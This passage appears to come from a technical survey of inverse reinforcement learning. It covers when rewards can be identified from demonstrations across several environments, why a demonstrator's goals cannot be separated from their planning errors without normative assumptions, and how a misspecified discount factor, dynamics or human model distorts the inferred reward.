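2. In each other state, let the agent choose between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise.
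3. Adjust each $\alpha$ by repeated halving until the agent is nearly indifferent. If the best state counts as 1 and the worst as 0, the state's reward is then $1 - \alpha$.

One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required precision. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, 21 experiments are enough.

Amin and Singh call such control over the environment unrealistic. If an experimenter has only a limited set of environments, they propose choosing at each step the one with the largest guaranteed reduction in the volume of rewards that still fit the observed behavior. They prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They tested it in a simulated ten-by-ten maze with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With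 a single maze, the average error in the worst-estimated square was above 5, even for the best of many combinations of maze layout and settings for the standard rule for selecting a reward.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) applies the idea to a setting closer to ordinary work. A person brings some concerns to every task, such as health, money, and moral and legal principles, and each task adds its own goal. The agent knows the task's reward but not the personal one, and the person acts on the sum of the two. If the agent can choose the tasks, it can keep one simple environment and vary only the task reward, again halving the remaining range each time. Because the task reward has known units, the scale of the personal reward is no longer ambiguous.

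In their other setting, the agent does not choose the tasks, and an adversary may choose them. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than $\varepsilon$. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and plans with the reward at its centre. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent fits a smaller ellipsoid around the remaining half. For a reward with $d$ unknown numbers, the agent makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, however many tasks it faces. It may still never identify the reward. For example, if every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes without learning anything more about the reward. The bound limits the number of mistakes but not their severity, so it is of little use where a single mistake could be serious.

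### When two environments are enough

A noisy demonstrator reveals more in each environment, so fewer environments may be enough. Cao and colleagues showed that one environment leaves the demonstrator's value function $v$ free. A second environment with dynamics $\tilde P$, discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ and observed policy $\tilde\pi$ has its own unknown value function $w$. The reward is the same in both, so the two formulas for it must agree for every state and action:

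$$v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') - w(s) + \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s') = \alpha\log\frac{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

In the house with 100 positions and four moves, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test, which a computer can run, of whether the environments differ enough. The left-hand side of the equations can be written as a matrix multiplying the unknown values. With $|\mathcal S|$ states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2|\mathcal S| - 1$, one less than the number of unknowns.

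Locking one door does not meet this condition. If G counts as a room that the agent enters and never leaves, the building has six unknown rewards. The demonstrator has a real choice only at A, so each version of the building supplies one number, which is how often the demonstrator heads for B. The two versions therefore supply two numbers, leaving four degrees of freedom. The locked door forces A and B to have the same potential, which rules out the shaped reward that gives 4.5 for heading to B. However, a potential of 5 on D would still fit both sets of recordings, and if the door to D later jammed, a robot with that reward would push against it forever.

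Randomly generated environments do better. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 sets of random dynamics for 18 states and five actions, and all of them reached the rank of 35 required to recover the reward up to a constant. In a grid of 100 squares, two levels of random slipping were also enough to recover it, as were two discount factors with the slipping held fixed.

They also prove that some rewards remain ambiguous however many demonstrators a learner watches. This happens when the state includes an *exogenous* variable, which changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather or the stock market. A person who hates rain and a person who loves it will act alike if they are otherwise the same and cannot affect the rain. The ambiguity does no harm as long as the variable stays beyond the agent's control. It would matter if, say, a robot learned from people who put up with street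 noise in a room with sealed windows, and then moved to a room where the windows open.

For this reason Rolland and colleagues also give a weaker condition, under which a reward that fits two environments will work in a particular third one. The condition holds if watching the demonstrator in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this in a grid with 400 states in which wind pushes the agent. After four demonstrators, each with a different wind pattern, more demonstrators added no information. The inferred reward was still wrong, but it produced the best policy under a wind pattern that the learner had not seen. They found a similar result in a model of a firm's investment decisions. Its matrix had a rank of only 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification, yet the inferred reward worked in a third economy with much larger productivity shocks.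 When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known items (sales, existing capital and investment), the learner recovered the exact weights.

### How different the environments have to be

The rank test is pass-or-fail and assumes that the learner knows each policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that passing it can mean very little with real recordings. Their example has two states, and the demonstrator earns a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other. In the first environment, actions have no effect on what happens next. In the second, one action in one state shifts the odds of the next state by a small amount $\beta$. The two environments pass the rank test for any $\beta$ above zero.

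A demonstrator with so little influence acts almost at random in both environments. The negative of the true reward, which penalises the good state, fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly in the first environment, and its error in the second shrinks towards zero along with $\beta$. A learner with a finite number of recordings could easily choose this negated reward. In a third environment, where actions control the next state, an agent with the negated reward avoids the good state whenever it can. It loses about 4.81 in total reward, compared with the 10 that a reward of 1 at every step would give.

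Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes or no answer with a measure of how much two environments differ, the *principal angles* between them. In each environment, the reward changes that don't affect behaviour form a flat subspace, like a plane within a larger space. If the subspaces for two environments almost coincide, a change that is invisible in one is almost invisible in the other, and cannot be detected from finite data. Wider angles make such changes easier to detect in the second environment. They prove that an inferred reward transfers to any dynamics if it is learned from two or more sufficiently different environments and fits each demonstrator closely enough.

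Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a single environment can guarantee transfer to nearby dynamics. Their result differs from Skalse and Abate's because they consider only rewards within fixed limits that depend on the state and action, so the learner cannot choose the enormous rewards that made a slightly worn rug look attractive.

### Letting the learner choose

When demonstrations are hard to obtain, it helps to collect them in informative environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has a finite set of environments and requests demonstrations in one of them at a time. The learner first goes through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each environment, it then calculates how strongly the demonstrator's policy would respond to a change in each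 part of the reward. It requests the next demonstration in the environment that would add the most information about the parts of the reward it has learned least about.

After the warm-up, the worst regret across the available environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward those environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the bound also includes an error that more demonstrations cannot reduce, which comes from the parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

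The tests of this used simulated problems with 20 states and five actions. Each method collected 100 demonstrations and was then judged by its worst regret over 1,000 unseen environments. In the "uniform" training sets, all ten environments differed to a similar degree, while in the "mixed" sets some were alike and others very different. The comparison included an earlier method by Buening and colleagues, which selects environments where the current reward estimate is likely to do worst, and RIME, which trains one policy to imitate demonstrators across several environments.

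| Method | Worst regret × 100, uniform set | Worst regret × 100, mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| The same IRL method, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

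The bottom two rows concern the usual argument for IRL, that a reward transfers better than a policy. When the demonstrations came from one environment, inferring a reward and planning again did worse in unfamiliar environments than copying the actions. IRL did better than copying when the learner saw the demonstrator in several environments, and choosing those environments well helped most when some differed more than others.

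In another test, the learner chose among 100 random mazes. By choosing actively, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it visited the mazes in turn. This version had no warm-up, so the theoretical guarantee does not cover it. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal. A demonstrator who can't reach a goal wanders evenly over the open squares, which shows that none of those squares is worth more than another.

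Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how noisy the demonstrator is. If the learner has the noise level wrong, their guarantees still hold, but with an additional error. In their experiments, the demonstrators were programs that fitted the assumed model exactly, and the environments were small enough to solve without approximation. The results therefore show how much the choice of environment can help under these conditions.

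### What has to hold across environments

All of these methods combine observations by assuming that the demonstrator has the same reward everywhere. Suppose a person avoids the rug at home because it belonged to a grandmother, but walks across an ordinary rug in a friend's house. A learner that records both as "rug" will look for an explanation in the dynamics. It may detect a problem, because the 400 equations for 200 unknowns will usually have no common solution if the two policies come from different rewards. But real recordings never satisfy the equations exactly, so the learner must decide whether a mismatch is noise or a change of reward. Repeated IRL allows goals to vary between tasks, but only by amounts the agent already knows.

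In the theorems, the list of states also stays the same, but a family that moves house gets new rooms. A table of rewards for the old rooms has no entries for the new ones. A reward built from features such as "hard floor" or "distance to the table" can carry over if the designer chose features that capture what the person cares about.

Some tasks allow more changes to the environment than others. Villin and colleagues point out that a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's mass, friction or starting position, and that a driving simulator can change the state of the road. Rolland and colleagues suggest using changes that happen anyway, as in an economy, where the same people adapt to new conditions over time. But researchers can't stage a real collision to find out how a driver weighs one injury against another, and the changes that happen anyway may all be nearly alike, with principal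 angles too small to reveal much.

Finally, the demonstrator has to act well in every environment, which requires knowing how each one works. Suppose the demonstrator arrives at the building, pushes the door to B once, finds it locked and goes round by D. A learner that expects optimal behaviour, and already knows the other rewards, can explain both choices only if a push is worth exactly 0.081. But the push was worth nothing to the demonstrator, who didn't know the door was locked.

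## Telling a demonstrator's goals from their mistakes

A learner needs some way to decide which actions were mistakes, such as the failed push at the locked door. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, serious errors are rare, but people make some of them repeatedly, such as underestimating how long a job will take. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer about people's goals if it assumes nothing about how well they pursue them.

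### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Their argument starts by defining the *planner*, $p$, as the process that turns what a person wants into what the person does. The planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The pair $(p, R)$ then represents a person with reward function $R$, and the person's behaviour is the policy $\pi = p(R)$.

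The next premise is that an observer sees only $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, to make its task as easy as they can. It can predict every action, so it would learn nothing from watching for longer. Every pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$ fits what it knows equally well.

Every reward function belongs to such a pair. For any reward, we can define a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives, and the two together produce the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the consequence is serious. A learner that knows how the demonstrator plans can use the behaviour to narrow the rewards down to a group, but a learner without that knowledge cannot exclude any.

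Suppose a woman who works on the fourth floor takes the stairs every day instead of the lift. She may like the stairs and act accordingly. She may take them out of habit, regardless of what she wants. Or she may hate the stairs and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. These explanations correspond to three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

| The woman on the stairs | Reward | Planner | Pair |
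|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the stairs and acts accordingly | 1 for the action that $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | $(p_g, R_\pi)$ |
| Takes the stairs whatever she wants | 0 for everything | Indifferent: returns $\pi$ for every reward | $(p_\pi, 0)$ |
| Hates the stairs and does the opposite of what she wants | $-1$ for the action that $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ |

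The pairs also differ on whether she makes mistakes. She never does if she likes the stairs or has no preference. But if she hates them, every trip is a mistake, and a helpful robot should steer her towards the lift.

Bayesian IRL has the same problem. To calculate the probability of the behaviour given each reward, it averages over planners, weighting each by how probable it is, and somebody has to supply those weights. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

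### What the ambiguity could cost

Suppose a robot has to act on the woman's behalf without knowing her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on its regret from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues. For any policy $\pi$ that the robot might follow from a state $s$,

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)(s),$$

where $R$ ranges over all rewards between $-1$ and 1. The left side is the robot's regret if the true reward is the least favourable one. The right side is half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

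The half comes from pairing each reward with its negative. Replacing $R$ with $-R$ turns the best policy into the worst, so the robot's regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ add up to the full gap between best and worst. At least one of them must therefore be half the gap or more. If the woman's preferred route is worth 1 and the other $-1$, a robot that picks a route for her risks a regret of 2 whichever it picks. Tossing a coin lowers its expected regret to 1, which is the lowest it can guarantee.

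Watching her in other buildings would not help. A second environment helped rule out shaped rewards because the learner knew how the demonstrator planned. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Applied to $-R$, it returns $p(R)$, the original behaviour, in every building. No choice of buildings can therefore distinguish someone who competently pursues $R$ from someone who wants the opposite and always defeats herself. Even with Amin and Singh's procedure, in which the experimenter sets the dynamics freely, a learner would recover $R$ if it assumed the demonstrator was optimal and $-R$ if it assumed she was perfectly self-defeating. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add this as a third kind of ambiguity to Amin and Singh's two.

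The bound describes the worst case, and the woman who always defeats herself seems far-fetched, so one might hope that a general preference for simple explanations would rule her out.

### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of an object.

1. Take a program that prints any pair that fits. One more short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, makes it print the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself.
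2. A few short instructions turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three degenerate pairs. One of them, for example, needs only the zero reward and the instruction to return $\pi$ for every input.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as any explanation of the behaviour can be.
4. Two minus signs turn any pair $(p, R)$ into the reversed pair $(-p, -R)$, so the reversed pair is hardly longer than the original.

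The proof covers these steps, provided that the programming language can express each instruction briefly. Simplicity favours the wrong pair only if the right pair, the one that matches human judgements about rationality, is clearly longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. They cannot prove this without a formal definition of the right pair, and they say such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

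Their evidence for the conjecture is that the right pair must contain information that the policy lacks. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. The policy already includes this behaviour, but the pair must also include a judgement about how much of each price was bias, and people judge this differently. In another study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about which answers to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

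The choice of programming language matters too. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair needs an enormously long one. A preference for short programs would then pick the right pair, but the designer would have to know that pair already. The length of the shortest program for a given pair differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as one likes. The theorem therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

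Explanations of similar length can also differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each additional bit, so a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. If the minus signs added ten bits, the prior would strongly favour one of the two opposite rewards, but nothing in the argument suggests that the favoured reward is the true one.

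Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner, and limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would probably still allow mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

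### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People often agree that someone else has made a mistake. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others want and how they err. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to infer people's goals. Their result therefore does not rule out inferring goals from behaviour, as long as some of the information comes from elsewhere.

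The most common normative assumption is that people are roughly good at getting what they want. It rules out the possibility that someone always acts against their own goals, and both the optimal and the Boltzmann-rational models are strict versions of it. It helps less when people make consistent errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. A learner that allows only for random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

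A learner that knows people usually underestimate such work can correct for it, but one that assumes the wrong bias may do harm. If it explains the student's behaviour by *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overvalue rewards that come soon, it might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues point out that we wouldn't want an assistant to delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

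When the learner does know the bias, an irrational demonstrator can be more informative than a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan and colleagues, a person stands near a hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their movement doesn't show which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But a learner that assumed the optimist was rational would need another explanation for the risk, perhaps that the person doesn't mind falling in.

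### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer the planner from demonstrations. They represented the planner as a *value iteration network*, a neural network built to approximate a standard planning algorithm. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a probability for each action. Training can adjust the network to fit known rewards, adjust the rewards to fit a known network, or adjust both at once.

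All of their methods assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption does not exclude the reversed pair, so each of their two main methods adds another.

- **Known rewards.** The learner first sees 7,000 demonstrated policies together with the rewards behind them, and trains the network to reproduce the policies. It then holds the network fixed and infers the rewards behind another 1,000.
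- **Near-optimality.** The learner has no known rewards. It trains the network on simulated optimal agents, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrated policies.

The demonstrators were programs in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. One program planned optimally. Two discounted hyperbolically, a "naive" one that did not account for its future changes in preference and a "sophisticated" one that did. A myopic program looked only a few steps ahead, and two others were over- or underconfident about where their moves would lead. Each of the six also had a noisy version. To score each method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally with the reward it inferred and recorded the percentage of the maximum true reward that this plan earned.

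| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann-rational | Known rewards | Near-optimality | Joint training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 2.6 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 2.6 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 2.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 2.6 |

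On average, learning the planner did better than assuming a fixed one. In the last column, the learner adjusted the network and the rewards together without starting from an optimal planner. The rewards it inferred were almost worthless, but its predictions were the best. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 63.6% for the version that started from near-optimality. This shows in practice the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, where the planner and rewards that best predict a person's actions can be useless as an account of what the person wants.

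Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helped much less than using a neural network as the planner hurt. With an exact planning algorithm that assumed optimality, the learner earned 98.1% from the optimal demonstrator and beat both learning methods on every biased demonstrator without noise. But their full results are more mixed than that conclusion. With the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned only 8.7%, and its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9%, well below both learning methods. In these grids, a better planner makes up for ignoring a consistent bias but not for ignoring noise.

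In the method with known rewards, a little outside knowledge helps the learner distinguish a reward from its negative. A planner that minimises reward would predict the wrong behaviour on any task whose reward the learner knows. In principle, a planner could still pursue reward on those tasks and avoid it on all the others. A preference for simplicity helps rule out such planners, because a single rule for every task is shorter than a rule with exceptions.

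This kind of calibration needs tasks where people's goals are clear. In a chess tournament, we can assume that the players want to win, so their losing moves show how they err. But a person's errors at chess may have little to do with how they misjudge a mortgage. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a constant planner very strong, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Their tests also used only programs designed to satisfy that assumption.

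### Unlimited data and computation

More data and faster computers would improve such methods, but Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that they would not address the main difficulty. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considered this problem wide open, even for a simple person in a toy world.

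Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair" rather than an afterthought because the usual way of improving a model, making its predictions more accurate, doesn't identify which behaviour is a mistake. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine do exactly what the person would do. To do better, the machine must separate the behaviour worth keeping from the mistakes. The joint training experiment supports his view, since the version with the most accurate predictions inferred much less useful rewards.

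Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He gives designing a city and running a company as examples of tasks outside this exception. The problem also does not affect plain imitation, because every combination of goals and error model that fits the demonstrator's behavior reproduces the same policy.

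Christiano thought cognitive science was more likely to show that the question of how people make decisions is badly defined than to eventually answer it. If researchers did find a single thing that the human brain optimises, he expected it to be something like reproductive success, which is not the answer people are looking for when they ask what someone wants.

### Wants and beliefs

False beliefs are part of the planner in this scheme. They make a demonstrator's goals hard to infer even when the demonstrator reasons flawlessly from those beliefs.

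Suppose a man walks to a shop one evening and finds it shut. He may have wanted bread and thought the shop was open, or he may have known it was shut and wanted the walk. Even if we know he went for bread, we can't tell how much he wanted it. Let the bread be worth $b$ to him, the walk have a utility of $-1$, and $q$ be his probability that the shop is open. His expected utility from going is $qb - 1$. This is 0.8 if he values the bread at 2 and is 90% sure the shop is open, and also 0.8 if he values it at 6 and is only 30% sure. A Boltzmann-rational man would set out equally often in both cases.

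More generally, Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour depends jointly on a person's rewards, beliefs about what follows from each action, and discount factor, but the observer sees only the behaviour. In the house with 100 positions and four moves, the policy was already not enough to determine the rewards, and by their count the beliefs add another 40,000 unknown numbers.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The economist can then estimate those probabilities from the data and treat the beliefs as known. The assumption allows for bad luck, since even a well-informed customer will sometimes walk to the shop for nothing if it shuts unexpectedly one evening in twenty. But if the shop changed its hours last month and the man hasn't heard, the learner will assume he knew it was shut and conclude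 that he likes the walk. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the dynamics, implicitly make the same assumption.

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives an example of one act that fits two opposite goals. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who could beat her hand only with one unlikely pair of cards but has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he will, judging by his confidence. We could find out which by examining how she reaches her decision, if we could be sure what each step in her reasoning represented. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting her behaviour there also requires many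 normative assumptions.

When the reward is known, an observer can instead infer the demonstrator's beliefs from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then estimate how each server thought serve direction affected the chance of winning. They attribute the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. But Rawat and Rust say there is little work on distinguishing irrational beliefs from an inability to optimise. A player who serves too often to one side may misjudge the odds, or may know them and still choose badly.

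## What happens when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Behaviour alone cannot show how a person plans, so a learner has to assume a model of the demonstrator, and the model will be at least slightly wrong. The discount factor is one likely source of error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that published estimates of how steeply people discount future rewards vary widely. Most IRL methods also assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk, but behavioural studies that Skalse and Abate recount in their longer paper suggest that people discount hyperbolically and are often sensitive to risk.

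### An impatient demonstrator

Suppose a woman can choose between a prize worth 1 now and a prize worth 3 in two steps. Her discount factor is 0.5, so the later prize is worth $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$ to her now, and she takes the early one. A learner knows that the early prize is worth 1 but assumes that her discount factor is 0.9. If the later prize is worth $x$, her choice implies to the learner that $0.81x$ is at most 1, so it concludes that the later prize is worth at most about 1.23.

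The error does no harm if the robot only has to repeat her choice, because a planner with the same wrong discount factor and a second prize worth less than 1.23 also takes the early prize. But if the robot later has to choose for her between the second prize and one worth 2, with no wait for either, it picks the one worth 2 and she loses 1.

More recordings don't help. Suppose the woman is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 4$ and the learner knows this. She now takes the early prize 73% of the time. From that frequency the learner correctly works out that the later prize is worth 0.75 to her at the moment of choice. It then divides by 0.81 instead of 0.25 and gets 0.93. After 100 choices its estimate typically lies within about 0.07 of 0.93, and after 10,000 choices within about 0.007. More data averages out the *random* error from the choices she happened to make, but the *systematic* error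 of 2.07 from the wrong discount factor remains, so the learner grows more confident in a wrong answer.

A better assumption does help:

| Discount factor the learner assumes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred value of the later prize | 0.93 | 1.53 | 2.08 | 2.48 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

In this example, the inferred reward improves smoothly as the model of the demonstrator improves. Whether this happens in general depends on the set of candidate rewards.

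### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors each of the three standard models can tolerate. Their learner has unlimited data, which removes random error, and may return any reward that would produce the observed policy if its model were true. The model tolerates an error if every reward the learner could return is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

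| Learner's model | The best policies come out right if | The ranking of all policies comes out right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The model is exactly right and the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action | No guarantee, even with the right model |
| Boltzmann-rational | The demonstrator sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Only $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the entropy weight $\alpha$ is wrong |

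As before, a wrong $\beta$ or $\alpha$ changes only the scale of the inferred reward. The Boltzmann-rational model also tolerates a much larger class of errors if the learner needs only the best policy. In the building with three routes, the doorway, detour and garden are worth 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5. Suppose the demonstrator uses the doorway 60% of the time, the garden 30% and the detour 10%, perhaps because the garden is pretty and easy to wander into. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly rank the doorway first but wrongly rank the garden second. This mistake doesn't affect the robot's choice until somebody closes the doorway. The robot then chooses the garden and gets 0.31 less than it would have from the detour.

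The optimal model has no such tolerance, and a single trip through the garden is enough to mislead a learner that uses it.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, except in trivial environments where actions have no effect. Skalse and Abate prove this for any model under which shaping and redistribution leave behaviour unchanged, which should cover almost any sensible model. They still thought in 2023 that a slightly wrong discount factor would presumably give the learner nearly the right optimal policies, but they left the question open.

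### Small errors with large effects

In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are even slightly wrong, no one can guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 away from the true reward, on a scale where a reward and its negative are at distance 1. Almost any two rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee of 0.5 would barely narrow down the true reward.

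The cause is again shaping that fails to cancel. Suppose a demonstrator in the small building has a discount factor of 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.91. The learner calculates that subtracting 91 from the reward for heading to doorway B and adding 100 to the reward for going on from B to the goal leaves the value of the direct route unchanged, since $-91 + 0.91 \times 100 = 0$. Under the demonstrator's discount factor, the same change lowers that value by 1, which is enough to make the detour look better. If the two discount factors were closer, larger changes to the rewards would have the same effect.

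For wrong dynamics, their example is a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and moves in other directions slip the same way. One reward gives 1 for every move that ends further right and $-1$ for every move that ends further left. Another gives $-1$ for moving straight right, 2 for moving diagonally right, 1 for moving straight left, and $-2$ for moving diagonally left. On the slippery floor, each action has the same average reward under both. Trying to move right, for example, averages $(-1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1$ under the second reward, just as it averages 1 under the first. The two rewards therefore lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the first reward sends the agent right and the second sends it left. A learner that wrongly believes the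 demonstrator was walking on a dry floor can therefore infer the opposite of what the demonstrator wanted.

Skalse and Abate also consider a demonstrator who deviates slightly from the model. Suppose two options differ by 0.01 in value. With $\beta = 1$, the model predicts that a person will take the better option 50.25% of the time. If a small quirk leads the person to take it 49.75% of the time, the learner infers that the other option is better. Considering only rewards of a reasonable size doesn't prevent this on its own, because a reward can consist of large numbers that cancel through shaping and leave only a tiny difference to influence the person's choices.

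These are all worst cases, and knowledge about the reward can exclude them. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper gives an extreme example in which only one transition carries any reward. The discount factor then no longer affects which policies are best, so an error in it does not harm planning. In the example of the two prizes, the learner had only one number left to infer, so it could not add shaping, and its error shrank as its assumption improved. But the designer has to be right about the restriction, because a learner that considers only a single rewarded transition will go wrong in a different way if the person cares about two.

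### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$, such as the value of the later prize, and assume that a learner with the right model would find a unique answer. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. They measure error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model matches the person's actual action probabilities and grows as the model gives lower probability to what the person does.

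When actions are continuous, Hong and colleagues can construct, for any set of recordings and any assumed model, a demonstrator whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The demonstrator can be as close to the model as they like, in every state and for every reward, and the squared error will still be more than half of the largest possible one. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and prefers low numbers when the reward parameter $\theta$ is low and high numbers when it is high. She fits the model except for one quirk, which is that when $\theta$ is almost 0, she greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The quirk hardly changes her behaviour overall because the interval is so small. But if the only recording shows her choosing 1, the learner infers that $\theta$ is about 1 when it is really about 0. They consider such cases unlikely in practice, since the quirk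 has to lie exactly where the recordings fall.

Their main theorem rules out such quirks by requiring *strong log-concavity*. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against $\theta$, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number $c$. This has to hold for every action, both for the person's real policy $\pi^*$ and for the learner's model $\tilde\pi$. Then

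$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

where the average on the right is over the states the person visits. With plenty of data, the reasoning is short. The learner chooses $\tilde\theta$ because its model fits the recordings best there. At the true $\theta^*$, the fit falls short of perfect by exactly the divergence, so moving to $\tilde\theta$ can improve it by no more than that. And since the curve bends by at least $c$ everywhere, a point where the fit is nearly at its peak must be close to the peak.

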